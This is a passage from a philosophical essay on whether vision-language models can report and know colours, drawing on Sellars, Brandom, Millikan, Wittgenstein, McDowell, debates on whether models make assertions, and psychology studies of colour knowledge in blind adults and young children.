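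On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state means also depends on what uses it. A frog's visual system produces a signal in response to small, dark, moving things, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue uses that signal. This mechanism survived in evolution because the signal coincided with food often enough. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that frog food is present, although other small, dark, moving things would also trigger it. She gives a similar analysis of the honeybee's dance, in which the length and direction of one movement correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

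In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau applies this approach to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help them survive. A monkey can therefore give a false alarm without knowing a language.

On these theories, a baby's or a bee's visual states can represent colours, and sometimes misrepresent them, without words. A model's states might do so too, since several of these philosophers allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution. Training keeps changes to the weights that bring the model's output closer to the training text, which is at least similar to learning. The engineers' intention that the model should name colours wouldn't be enough. These theories are meant to explain how anything can represent something, so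 they can't start from intentions, which already represent things.

It is harder to say what the model's states would have the function of indicating. Training on captions favours weights that predict the words people wrote, and people may write "red strawberries" under a photograph taken at dusk whose pixels are nearly grey. Such captions train the model to report the colours of objects instead of pixels, but they also strengthen its colour prior. The states might have the function of indicating what a person would write about the picture, which usually but not always matches the colour shown.

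Paul Pietroski (1992) used an invented species, the kimu, to argue that Millikan's theory can give the wrong answer about what a state represents. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the brain state represents red, but on Millikan's theory it represents a place free of predators, because that is what helped the kimu to survive. If Pietroski is right, a model's states may not represent what its training favoured.

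Also, under function-based theories, researchers cannot determine what a model represents by testing its answers alone. Two networks with identical weights could represent different things if they had different histories, so researchers would also need to know how a model was trained.

A Sellarsian can accept much of this and still deny that the monkey applies a concept. The monkey can be wrong about the leopard, but it can't withdraw the call on the ground that it conflicts with something else it has claimed. Sellars later allowed, in *Mental Events* (1981), that animals can represent objects as having certain characteristics, though without logical notions such as "not" and "all". If function-based theories are right, something can represent a colour, and be wrong about it, without drawing inferences. The remaining disagreement is over whether that is enough for a colour concept.

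### Price on recognition without words

H. H. Price, from whom Sellars took the phrase "thermometer view", thought that animals and small children do recognise things. In *Thinking and Experience* (1953), he treated recognition as more basic than the use of words. Recognising something means noticing it as an instance of a characteristic one has met before. He distinguished recognising a simple quality, such as red, from recognising something by signs, such as a piece of lead by its grey colour and weight. For Price, a concept is a capacity that shows itself both in recognising instances and in thinking about them when they are absent. Words usually help with thinking about absent instances, but a cat can recognise a mouse without the word "mouse".

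A good argument for putting recognition before words is that people have to recognise words too. A child who learns "red" hears it in different voices and has to treat them all as the same word. If recognition always needed a word, the child would need another word to recognise "red", and a further word to recognise that one.

A Sellarsian would reply that the child only has to respond to the sounds in the same way, without being aware of them *as* the same. Sellars said much the same about a child's early responses to red things. The reply stops the regress, but someone on Price's side will say that this consistent response is already a simple form of recognition. An experiment on babies probably could not settle the matter, since both sides expect babies to sort the blocks correctly.

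The argument from words has less force for language models. Before the model starts its work, a program converts the text into tokens and gives every occurrence of the same token the same number. The model therefore doesn't have to learn that two occurrences of "blue" are the same word, as a child does with two voices. (It does have to learn that "blue" and "BLUE" are related, because they normally have different numbers.)

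On Price's view, we should look for recognition in what a model can do before it puts a colour into words. For instance, it could match two patches of the same unfamiliar shade, or pick the odd one out, without naming any colour. The attention heads that Gandikota and colleagues found, which retrieve information about a picture before the model chooses a word, also matter more on Price's view than on Brandom's. But Price was talking about noticing a characteristic, and a system can contain information without noticing anything.

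### Wittgenstein on samples and training

*Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by the Austrian-born philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, puts the use of words first. In §381, he asks how he recognises that a colour is red, and suggests that one answer would be "I have learnt English".

Wittgenstein partly rejects the question of what recognition requires. He questions the idea that a person sees a colour, recognises it inwardly and then finds its name. In §239 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he considers a version of this idea in which someone who hears "red" calls up a mental image and picks the colour that matches it. The person would then need to know that the image is red. If that takes another image, the explanation never ends. If it doesn't, the person could have picked the right colour without the first image.

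Wittgenstein instead describes what people do with colour words. In §1 of *Philosophical Investigations*, a shopper hands over a slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper finds "red" in a chart, looks at the colour sample beside it and takes apples of that colour. The sample works as part of the language. In §50, Wittgenstein imagines that people keep a standard sample of sepia in Paris, like the standard metre, and define "sepia" as its colour. He says it makes no sense to state that this sample is or isn't sepia, because people use it to say whether other things are sepia.

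Pointing at a sample isn't enough to teach a word. If someone points at a brown card and says "that's sepia", the learner has to know that "sepia" is a colour word and not the name of the card or its shape. This is close to Sellars's objection to the simple association story. Wittgenstein thought that a child begins with training (his German word also applies to training animals) and gradually joins a shared practice.

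Unlike Sellars's harder hurdle, his account does not require speakers to know a general fact about their own reliability. Speakers can give reasons for a colour word up to a point, for example by showing a sample, but eventually they run out of reasons and can only say that this is how they use the word. They do need to agree with other speakers in most of their judgements, or there would be no shared practice to take part in.

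A baby who sorts blocks correctly has not yet joined this practice. We can call a block in the wrong pile a mistake by our standard, but the baby can't use a sample to check or correct the choice. Sellars would agree with most of this, and would add that a speaker who can't say when to trust "this is red" doesn't yet express knowledge by saying it.

For Wittgenstein, learning a colour word means being able to use it as others do. A model seems well placed to answer "I have learnt English", since it was trained largely on what English speakers have written, but its use of colour words can also be tested. A researcher could show it a card of an unusual shade, call the shade "tove", and ask which of several objects are tove, whether a tove thing could also be grey all over, and what to do if the card fades. A model that handled many such requests would be doing more with the sample than matching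 pixels. Wittgenstein's remarks don't settle whether it would be taking part in the practice of using colour words or only producing the right words.

### The objection from experience

McDowell and others think Brandom's account omits sensory experience, which Sellars included. Brandom treats conscious sensation as a detail of how people's reliable reactions happen to work. He cites the chicken-sexers of philosophical folklore, who supposedly tell male chicks from female ones without any experience that shows them the difference. He thinks that if people can make reliable claims in that way, experience isn't essential to observation.

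deVries and Coates, in *Brandom’s Two-Ply Error*, reply that for Sellars observation has a sensory part in addition to the two that Brandom describes. A sensation leads an observer to say "that's red" without inference, usually without the observer paying any attention to the sensation itself. This part is what distinguishes seeing a red apple from merely thinking about one.

The disagreement extends to Brandom's claim that "it looks green" isn't a report. deVries and Coates point out that "looks" statements can be false, as when a psychology student misdescribes the conditions that produce an illusion. People also reason with them, for instance from "it looks scarlet" to "it looks red". On their reading, and McDowell's, the speaker is reporting an experience. Sellars's essay supports them, because he wrote that someone who says "X looks green to me now" is reporting a fact about their experience.

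On this reading, a model that has no experiences makes a false statement about itself when it says that a tie "looks green", but on Brandom's reading it may be doing just what John learned to do in the tie shop. Researchers can avoid this problem in the withholding test by also accepting answers such as "I can't tell under this lamp", which don't mention how anything looks.

*Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (deVries, 2011) argues that Brandom's neglect of sensation is a serious fault in itself, not only a misreading of Sellars. DeVries objects that, for Brandom, perceiving differs from the rusting of iron only in the kind of state it produces, such as a belief.

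He also argues that we need to appeal to sensations to explain some errors. Someone may seem to see a red ball where there is none, even when they haven't been hasty or inattentive. A natural explanation is that they are in the sensory state that a red ball would normally cause. deVries compares such states to a window, which people look through without noticing unless it is dirty. He adds that people with blindsight respond correctly to things in front of them without conscious sensation.

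These cases don't all favour deVries. Blindsight shows that people can sometimes respond correctly to what is present without a conscious sensation, as Brandom would expect. But people with blindsight usually answer only when an experimenter presses them to guess, so they are poor examples of ordinary observers. The argument from illusions shows that an error can occur before a person applies a concept. A model's image encoder can also make an error before the model chooses a word, and few people would take that alone as evidence of sensation.

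McDowell and deVries also disagree about what sensation is. McDowell regards experience as a single thing, sensory consciousness that concepts have already shaped. He thinks we get the idea of a sensation by leaving out part of that experience. deVries compares this to splitting a movement into horizontal and vertical components, neither of which is a separate thing. He objects that McDowell's view gives scientists nothing to investigate.

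According to deVries, Sellars held that sensations help guide behaviour, and that they resemble and differ from one another much as the colours of objects do. A sensation of red, for example, is more like a sensation of orange than one of green. Researchers could check whether a model's activations have this pattern of similarities. But Sellars also thought that sensations have a quality of their own that enables them to help guide behaviour, and a matching pattern wouldn't show that the activations have such a quality.

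On this view, babies and animals have colour sensations but not colour concepts. A model might instead have learned much of the use of colour words without having any sensations. McDowell mentions that people born blind may have a version of colour concepts, but he thinks the usual version gets part of its content from its use in observation. A follower of Brandom could reply that a model already uses colour concepts in observation when it responds to pictures. McDowell would deny this unless the model had experiences.

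### The accounts compared

| Account | What a model would need | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | A belief about the colour, from a process that is usually right | Reliability |
| Brandom's compromise | A grasp of what the colour word implies, and someone who can vouch for its answers | Reliability and inference |
| Dretske and Millikan | An internal state with the function of indicating the colour | Source, along with evidence about training |
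| Price | An ability to recognise the colour without using a word for it | Reliability and source, in tasks without colour words |
| Wittgenstein | Mastery of a shared practice with colour words and samples | Reliability and inference |
| McDowell | Experience of colour, and knowledge of when its colour answers are reliable | Self-knowledge; none of the five for experience |
| deVries and Coates | A sensory state that leads to the colour answer without inference | Source in part; none of the five for sensation |

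## Whether a language model can make a claim at all

A report is a kind of claim, so if language models can't make claims, none of their answers about colour are reports. A model that passed all five tests would then have shown only that it can produce the sentences a good reporter would produce. Some philosophers think models can do no more than this, while others think models already make claims or come close to making them.

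If Price is right that recognition comes before words, a model that can't make claims might still recognise colours. Sellars and Brandom tie concepts to language, so on their accounts a system that can't make claims has no colour concepts to apply.

### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that models only simulate claims. The argument relies on Brandom's account of a claim as a commitment that others can ask the speaker to defend. The commentary restates and extends Sambrotta's earlier paper, named in its title.

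The argument starts from the difference between following a rule and behaving as the rule requires. A chess player who moves a bishop diagonally is following a rule, but a cat that happens to push the bishop diagonally to the same square isn't. Sambrotta argues that a language model is like the cat, though its behaviour fits the rules far more consistently. If a model calls a strawberry blue and then denies that it is green all over, its answers fit the pattern of good inference, but on this view calling the strawberry blue didn't commit the model to the denial.

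Brandom rejects "regularism", the theory that a cat that moved bishops correctly every time would be following the rule, because a regularity alone doesn't settle what would count as a mistake. Suppose a model says "blue" about 1,000 blue objects in daylight and then "black" about a blue object under an orange lamp. We call the last answer wrong because the rule for "blue" covers that object too. But all 1,001 answers also fit the pattern of saying "blue" about blue things in daylight and "black" about blue things under orange lamps, so we can't tell from the answers alone which pattern is the rule.

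Brandom calls the theory that people follow a rule by consulting an explicit statement of it "regulism". Wittgenstein had already pointed out that such a statement needs interpreting, and that if interpreting it takes another rule, the process never ends. So adding "name colours only in good light" to a model's instructions would not by itself make the model a follower of that rule.

Brandom and Sambrotta think that rules depend on a social practice in which people treat one another as committed to claims and entitled to some of them. Brandom (2018) writes that a speaker's entitlement is "always potentially at issue". A parent who tells a child "no, that's purple" classifies the child's answer as wrong and also treats the child as having said something that the child now has to defend or take back. According to Sambrotta, nobody is in that position when a model answers. A model may give reasons,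 respond to challenges and withdraw its statements, but what it has learned is which words usually follow which.

The objection to regularism is good, but it also applies to people. A complete list of the occasions on which someone has said "blue" would fit many patterns too. If people are still bound by a rule because others hold them to it, then describing how a model computes its answers can't show that no rule binds the model, just as describing a person's neurons can't show that no rule binds the person. Sambrotta therefore needs a further premise, that models can't respond to norms *as* norms, and supports it mainly by comparing how models and children learn.

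### Whether correction holds a model to account

Sambrotta's description fits training on captions well, since the standard there is what the caption says, whether or not it is true.

Training on human feedback is different. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))).

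If *A* scores two points more than *B*, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer *A* about 88% of the time. Further training then changes the model's weights so that its answers score higher. If the picture shows a blue strawberry and the answers are "blue" and "red", the raters prefer "blue", so training favours it, even though "red" is much more common in sentences about strawberries.

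Sambrotta accepts that feedback training introduces correction, but maintains that the norms a model learns from it are still statistical. That conclusion seems premature, because the raters judge whether an answer is right, and their judgement can go against the statistics of the text. Sellars and Brandom both accept that a child's colour words also begin as trained habits. If a child can learn to make claims from that start, we need a reason to think a model can't.

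Feedback training could help to produce a system that people can hold to account, but it plausibly doesn't amount to holding the system to account. A piano tuner who hears a flat note judges it by a real musical standard and corrects the piano, but doesn't hold the piano to account. Similarly, a rater marks a piece of text and a program later adjusts some weights, but the rater doesn't ask the model to take anything back. The score also leaves out the rater's reasons, so "blue" may score higher because it is true or because it sounds more confident.

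Correction in conversation is more like correction between people. Suppose a model says "This strawberry is blue" and the user objects that the lighting only makes it look blue. The model can reply that the plate in the picture looks white, or it can withdraw its answer. Its reply can depend on the user's reason for objecting, whereas a piano can't respond to reasons. If a report only has to be open to challenge and correction, the model's statement seems to qualify.

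A defender of Sambrotta's view could reply that the model may produce the words of a withdrawal without withdrawing anything. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) challenged one short answer from Claude Sonnet about AI companions and concluded that the model could discuss revising its position but "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This is weak evidence about models in general because it rests on a single answer.

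Another difficulty is that the correction usually doesn't last. It changes the activations for the rest of the conversation but not the weights, so the next user who uploads the picture may well get "blue" again. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, summarises a similar point by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, that we can change people by asking for their reasons but can't change current models this way.

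How serious this problem is depends on what counts as the speaker. If the speaker is the model as it runs in one conversation, it can keep its commitments for as long as it exists. If the speaker is the set of weights, it may be telling one user that the strawberry is blue and another that it is white under a blue lamp, and neither user can point out the contradiction. A commitment has to belong to a speaker, and there is no agreed way to identify the speaker here. This may be a better reason to doubt that models make claims than the statistical nature of their training.

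### Whether assertion requires respect for the listener

Many philosophers say that chatbots make assertions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, cites nine works that say so and argues against them. The argument draws on the British philosopher Paul Grice and doesn't depend on Brandom. Grice described conversation as a joint activity in which speakers normally try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

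Almotahari adds that cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for their listeners. This is a disposition to take proper account of the listener's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It differs from admiration, since someone may admire a stamp collector's knowledge without letting it affect any decision. A speaker with discursive respect will leave some things unsaid and take care to get others right.

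The argument then runs as follows. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect. Current models are incapable of discursive respect, so they are incapable of cooperative speech. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do in the best cases, by giving their word. This takes the ability to speak cooperatively, so current models can't make assertions. (A liar still can, because a liar is able to cooperate and chooses not to.)

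Almotahari's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that models are incapable of discursive respect, and the support for this premise is partly moral. In a joint activity that relies on cooperation, anyone who accepts the other person's respect and gives none back is "mooching". So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that we don't owe them respect, and concludes that they have no discursive respect for us.

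Almotahari considers the reply that a model might make a "quasi-assertion", which passes on knowledge as an assertion does but without the beliefs and intentions behind it. Freiman and Miller (2020) gave the example of an airport announcement. They asked why it should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker and passengers learn the same thing. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it isn't how people pass on knowledge when they give their word. On this view, someone who learns the strawberry's colour from a model may be learning it much as they learn the time from a clock.

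The moral step is open to question. Suppose a colour-blind shopper asks a model which of two strawberries is ripe, and the model answers "the one on the left" instead of "the red one". It has adjusted its answer to what the shopper can use. If deliberating only means processing information about the listener's goal to choose an answer, this is some evidence of discursive respect. We could then reverse Almotahari's argument and conclude that we do owe models some respect as partners in conversation. That might not be demanding, since we would only have to take account of the model's own conversational goals, if it has any. Almotahari would presumably say that real deliberation involves more, but then the argument depends on what deliberation is, and the point about mooching adds little.

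Even if the argument succeeds, it may not show that models can't make reports. Almotahari uses "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge and allows that others use the word for a wider range of statements. Brandom's account of a claim requires that others can hold the speaker to it, but not that the speaker cares about the listener. So a model's statement that the strawberry is blue might be a claim in Brandom's sense even if it isn't an assertion in Almotahari's.

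### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model's output "This strawberry is blue" is neither true nor false, whatever colour the strawberry is. People can still learn things from the output, as they learn from smoke that there is a fire.

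One reply is that models borrow their meanings from us, as people do from each other. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to mean elm, because other speakers know the difference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) allows that models could in principle have concepts that match ours through this kind of deference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply. Their rejection is reasonable if deferring requires intention, because a model without intentions couldn't do it.

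Another reply is that models do have intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious. An interpretationist would check whether "it is trying to tell the user the colour" predicts what a model does across a range of situations, including ones where a wrong answer would please the user more.

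One can also deny that meaning depends on intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes an argument by Piantadosi and Hill (2022) that models probably capture important parts of word meaning, because those parts depend on how concepts relate to one another, and a model's vectors have roughly the same pattern of relations as human concepts. The paper adds that traditional theories of this kind require sensitivity to inferences, and that it is debatable whether similar vectors are enough. For example, "navy" and "green" may both have vectors close to that of "blue", but being navy implies being blue, while being green all over excludes it. Distance alone doesn't distinguish the two relations. But a model computes much more than distances, so it might still be able to make these inferences, and this should be tested.

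### Learning "red" from claims alone

Inferentialism, the view that inferences determine what sentences mean, also provides the most developed argument that language models can make claims. Ryan Simonelli defends this argument in a 2026 paper, *Sapience without sentience*. In Brandom's terms, "sapience" is conceptual understanding and "sentience" is the kind of awareness that animals have. Sambrotta cites the paper as an example of the proposal that something could have conceptual understanding without being sentient.

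An obvious objection is that the meaning of "red" must have something to do with seeing red things. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) had already offered an answer, though without discussing language models. Most readers of Brandom think he explains the meaning of "red" by two kinds of rule. One kind connects claims with other claims, for example "the ball is scarlet" with "the ball is red". The other connects perception with claims, such as the rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red". Brandom calls a theory with both kinds "strong" inferentialism. *Hyper-inferentialism* allows only the first kind, and most philosophers have thought it hopeless for words like "red".

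Simonelli argues that the strong version is circular. The theory is supposed to explain what "red" means without taking the concept of red for granted, but its rule about perception applies to people who see *red* things, so we have to know already what it is for something to be red. According to Simonelli, Michael Kremer and McDowell accept that inference alone can't explain the concept, and Kremer thinks that we also need our experience of things as red. Simonelli instead replaces the rule about perception with inferences that one person makes about another.

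Suppose that Ana is looking at the blue strawberry and Ben is deciding what to make of her. Adapted to this case, Simonelli's rules work as follows:

1. Ben accepts "The strawberry is blue", "The lighting is good" and "The strawberry is in front of Ana". He is then committed to "Ana is positioned to see that the strawberry is blue".
2. Ben also accepts "Ana is a capable perceiver of the colours of things". He may assume this if she is an adult human being, but not if he thinks she is colour-blind. He is now entitled to "Ana sees that the strawberry is blue".
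3. If Ben claims that Ana sees that the strawberry is blue, he is committed to "Ana knows that the strawberry is blue".
4. In saying that Ana knows this, Ben treats her as committed and entitled to the claim that the strawberry is blue, and commits himself to it too.

Every step leads from claims to another claim or to a judgement about what someone is entitled to claim. The rules connect "blue" with seeing, but no rule starts from an experience of blue. Ana doesn't go through any of these steps herself, so her report is still noninferential in Brandom's sense.

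McDowell worried that a theory of this kind would leave thought "spinning in the void", with no contact with the world. Simonelli replies that light, brains and coloured objects help explain why we have the rules we do, but aren't part of what the words mean. Simonelli even thinks that raspberries and stop signs aren't really red. They have properties that lead us to use "red" as we do, but none of these is the property the word expresses.

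If hyper-inferentialism is right, everything that fixes the meaning of "blue" could in principle appear in text. A text-only model that had mastered the inferences would have everything it needed to understand the word, though it still couldn't make colour reports. A vision-language model could also apply the word to pictures. Whether we should treat it as entitled to say "This strawberry is blue" would depend on whether it can perceive colours competently. We can assume by default that an adult human can, but we have to check whether a model can.

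Inferentialism also gives researchers more to check than simple implications between sentences. Brandom's theory covers what happens when one word replaces another, so that "this strawberry is navy" supports "this strawberry is blue" but not the reverse. It also covers words such as "it", so if a model says "This strawberry is blue" and then "It will stain the cream", the second sentence has to be about the same strawberry. Agreement between people is a poor account of what makes a colour report true, though some inferentialists might accept it and say that feedback training supplies the agreement. A blue strawberry would still be blue if every rater had a faulty screen and agreed that it was purple.

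Hyper-inferentialism answers the objection that a model can't understand "blue" because it has never experienced the colour, but it doesn't answer Sambrotta's objection that models have no commitments or entitlements. Simonelli's rules concern what someone who is already committed and entitled to one claim is committed or entitled to next. A dictionary also contains many of the connections between "blue" and other words without understanding them. Unlike a dictionary, a model can go from one claim to the next in cases that nobody has written down, but the two philosophers disagree about whether that makes it a participant.

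### Positions in between

Several philosophers have proposed that a model's sentences are something like claims, but not ordinary claims made by the model. Sambrotta discusses four of these proposals in a commentary and rejects or goes beyond each one.

*Proxy assertion* is assertion on somebody else's behalf, as when a company's recorded message tells callers its opening hours. Sambrotta objects that there is usually no identifiable person or organisation behind a chatbot's answer. That is often true, but if a fruit seller uses a model to describe its stock from photographs and publishes "This strawberry is blue", the seller is answerable for the description. This is still an odd kind of report, because the seller makes the claim without having looked at the fruit, and the model that processed the picture doesn't make the claim. As when a weather service automatically publishes thermometer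 readings, somebody stands behind the claim although nobody has recognised anything by looking.

Williams and Bayne (2024) suggest that assertion comes in degrees and that models make *proto-assertions*, somewhat as small children do when they are learning to talk. On this view, "This strawberry is blue" could be partly a claim, and more fully a claim if the model can say what follows from it. Sambrotta objects that models don't have a partial grasp of the norms of inference, because they respond to statistical norms instead. This objection repeats the disputed point about training. A better objection might be that a model can get better at inference without anyone starting to hold it responsible for what it says, whereas a child gradually takes on that responsibility.

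Butlin and Viebahn (2023) emphasise that assertion requires more than fluent output. The output must have the function of describing something, and the speaker must be open to sanctions. If developers train a model to answer accurately about pictures, "This strawberry is blue" plausibly has that function. It is less clear whether the model is open to sanctions. A user can complain about a wrong colour or stop using the model, and the developer can retrain it. But the developer is the one who loses a customer, and retraining may be more like repairing the model than penalising it. A person who keeps getting colours wrong loses credibility and so has a reason to be more careful. Whether a model could have such a reason depends on whether anything matters to it, or on whether sanctions can work even if nothing does.

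Mallory (2023) explains talk with chatbots as *make-believe*. People sometimes pretend in order to convey facts, as when they say that a town is on the toe of Italy's boot. The listener learns where the town is without thinking that Italy is a boot. Similarly, a user might treat "This strawberry is blue" as if an assistant had looked at the picture and told them, and learn the real colour from it. This explains how the answer can be useful without being a claim. It fits less well with users who rely on a model's answers and complain when they are false, since they don't appear to be pretending. Mallory could reply that people can take part in a pretence without thinking of it as one.

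Sambrotta adopts part of this account and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts". The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some speech acts succeed only in the right conditions. If a passer-by says "I pronounce you married", nobody is married, even though the words are correct. Sambrotta argues that "This strawberry is blue" fails in a similar way when a model produces it, because nobody takes on the commitment. This failure is much harder to notice than the one at the wedding, since the user gets the same information about the strawberry either way. The user may notice it only when the answer turns out to be false and nobody has to take it back.

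### What an experiment could change

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model has said something when it answers that Paris is the capital of France, and treats the question as depending on one's theory of what speaking involves. Millière and Buckner similarly trace disputes about what models can do to deeper disagreements about language and thought. Much of this debate does come from such disagreements, but some positions also depend on facts about what models do.

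Experiments can challenge the case for models more easily than the case against. If a model has mastered the inferential role of "blue", it should pass the inference test, even with unfamiliar colour words and unusual combinations of claims. If correction in conversation holds a model to account, the model should respond differently to good and bad objections. Suppose a model has said that a strawberry is blue. One user points out that the white plate beside it looks blue too, so the light must be blue. Another says only "I don't think so". If the model withdraws its answer just as readily in both cases, it is responding to pressure instead of reasons, and the case for calling its answer a claim is weaker.

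Asking a model the same question several times also helps show whether it is committed to an answer. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can succeed in referring to things and still make false or unstable statements about them, and therefore turns to commitment and accountability. If a model calls the same strawberry blue in one conversation, purple in the next and blue again in a third, it is hard to say which colour it is committed to.

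Good results wouldn't refute Sambrotta, who says explicitly that output alone can't show that a system understands. That doesn't make the position empty, because we can't tell the status of a person's promise or signature from their behaviour alone either. But Sambrotta has to defend the position by argument and can't cite the failures of today's models as proof, because better models might stop making those mistakes without changing the argument.

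Experiments are also unlikely to settle whether we owe models respect, whether literal meaning requires intentions, or whether users are engaged in make-believe when they don't think they are. We could learn more about what models and users do by studying their behaviour, but people would still disagree about what to call it.

On some of these views, a change in law or custom could matter more than any experiment. If a company accepted responsibility for every colour its model names, "This strawberry is blue" could become a proxy assertion by the company, even if the model's weights stayed the same. Brandom's comparison with the legal age for taking out a loan suggests that people might one day hold a model itself responsible. They would first have to decide what they were holding responsible and what it would have to do when its answer was wrong.

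## Humans and animals in whom colour naming and colour knowledge come apart

Most adults can see a colour, name it and say what follows from the name, so their answers don't show which of these abilities they used. Some people and animals have one of these abilities without another. To study them, psychologists designed tests that measure each ability separately, and several of these tests could also be used on models.

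### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth can't report colours by sight, but many know a good deal about them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, cites studies in which blind people judged red closer to orange than to green.

They might have learned this by remembering what sighted people say. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested that explanation. They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They compared how often each group had put any two animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a white pile with polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pink one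 with pigs and flamingos, but the blind group's sorting contained no such clusters.

If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe. The researchers measured ease of description by the chance that two words drawn from sighted people's descriptions of their piles would be the same, which was 0.47 for colour and 0.11 for shape. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind, which is a good guide to shape but a poor guide to colour. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, as most fish do.

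The blind and sighted groups agreed closely (0.83) when they sorted animals by habitat, so the blind participants had no general trouble with the sorting task. But the results don't rule out an explanation that goes back to the philosopher John Locke. Blind people have felt shapes but have never experienced colours, so a description of a shape may tell them more than a description of a colour.

Blind people did much better on general questions about colour. *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* (Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues, 2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow, but both groups thought that two natural things, such as lemons, were more likely to match than two cars. *Shared understanding of color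 among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) described this work more fully, including a control question about how likely it was that two people would use the object in the same way. On this question, both groups rated cars higher than natural things such as leaves, so they weren't just rating natural things as more uniform in every way. The same pattern appeared with invented objects, whose colours nobody could have memorised.

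Blind people also know something about standard conditions. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults which colour word to use for invented objects that had one colour by day and another by night. Both groups usually chose the daytime colour, but switched to the night-time colour if the object was made for use at night. So a person who has never seen a colour can know what John learned in the tie shop, that daylight is normally the right light for naming colours.

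These participants pass much of the inference test but fall short on the source test. A blind person who is handed a banana may recognise it by touch and correctly say "yellow", but the answer comes from knowing what kind of object it is, like an answer from a colour prior.

People can also know the colours of objects without using them to group the objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them. Blind and sighted people may also process colour differently even when they make similar judgements about it. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a brain-imaging study found that visual cortex encoded the similarity of colour words in sighted people, whereas language-related regions did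 so in blind people.

### Children's first colour words

Young children often answer "What colour is it?" with the wrong colour word. They seem to know that the question calls for a colour word before they can choose the right one. Sandhofer and Smith (1999), in *Learning Color Words Involves Learning a System of Mappings*, therefore tested separately whether children connect the question with words like "red", red things with other red things, and the word "red" with red things. To answer correctly, a child has to connect the question, the word and the colour.

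On one view, children learn the links between words well before they learn which colours the words stand for. *The Enigma of Number* compares sighted children who are starting to use colour words with blind children. Both can say "yellow banana", but neither can pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour. If that is right, toddlers learn to use "yellow" much as a text-only model does, from the links between words.

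Wagner, Dobkins and Barner (2012), in *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process*, found that children's mistakes are more orderly than this suggests. They asked 98 children, aged 22 months to five years, to name 11 colours twice, once on cut-out fish and once on squares in a book. In 76% of cases where a child used a colour word wrongly at least once, the child also used it for both samples of the right colour. For example, a child who called an orange fish "red" usually called the red fish and the red square "red" too.

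A child who said "red" to everything would pass this check without knowing anything about red, so the researchers calculated how often children would pass by chance. If a child said "red" on 6 of 22 trials, the chance of saying it for two particular samples would be (6/22)², or about 7%. Across all the children and misused words, the expected figure was about 5%. The children also tended to confuse neighbouring colours, which made up 52% of errors, compared with 27% expected by chance.

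The evidence is weakest for the children who did not use any colour word as an adult would, because there were only eight of them. Like the other children, they usually applied a misused word to its proper colour as well (72%, against 23% expected by chance), but only 26% of their errors involved neighbouring colours, against 18% expected by chance.

A simpler explanation for the main result could be that children know orange isn't red but say "red" for lack of a better word. In a second experiment, Wagner and colleagues asked 20 children to hand over fish of particular colours, so the children didn't have to find a word themselves. A child with an exact meaning for "red" should always choose the red fish, and a child who doesn't know "orange" should choose at random. The children chose wrongly on 79 of 216 trials, and in 58% of those errors they chose a neighbouring colour, compared with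 30% expected by chance. This suggests that the children applied the words to too wide a range of colours. *Slow mapping* (2013), the journal version, draws the same conclusion.

These children would do badly on a reliability test that used adult boundaries, but fairly well on the source test, because even their wrong answers depend on the colour shown. They can't learn where the boundaries are from eyesight alone, because languages differ. Some languages with four basic colour words separate red from yellow, for instance, and others don't. A model that calls an orange fish "red" might similarly have a boundary in the wrong place, which is a different fault from ignoring the picture.

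### Patients who can't name the colours they see

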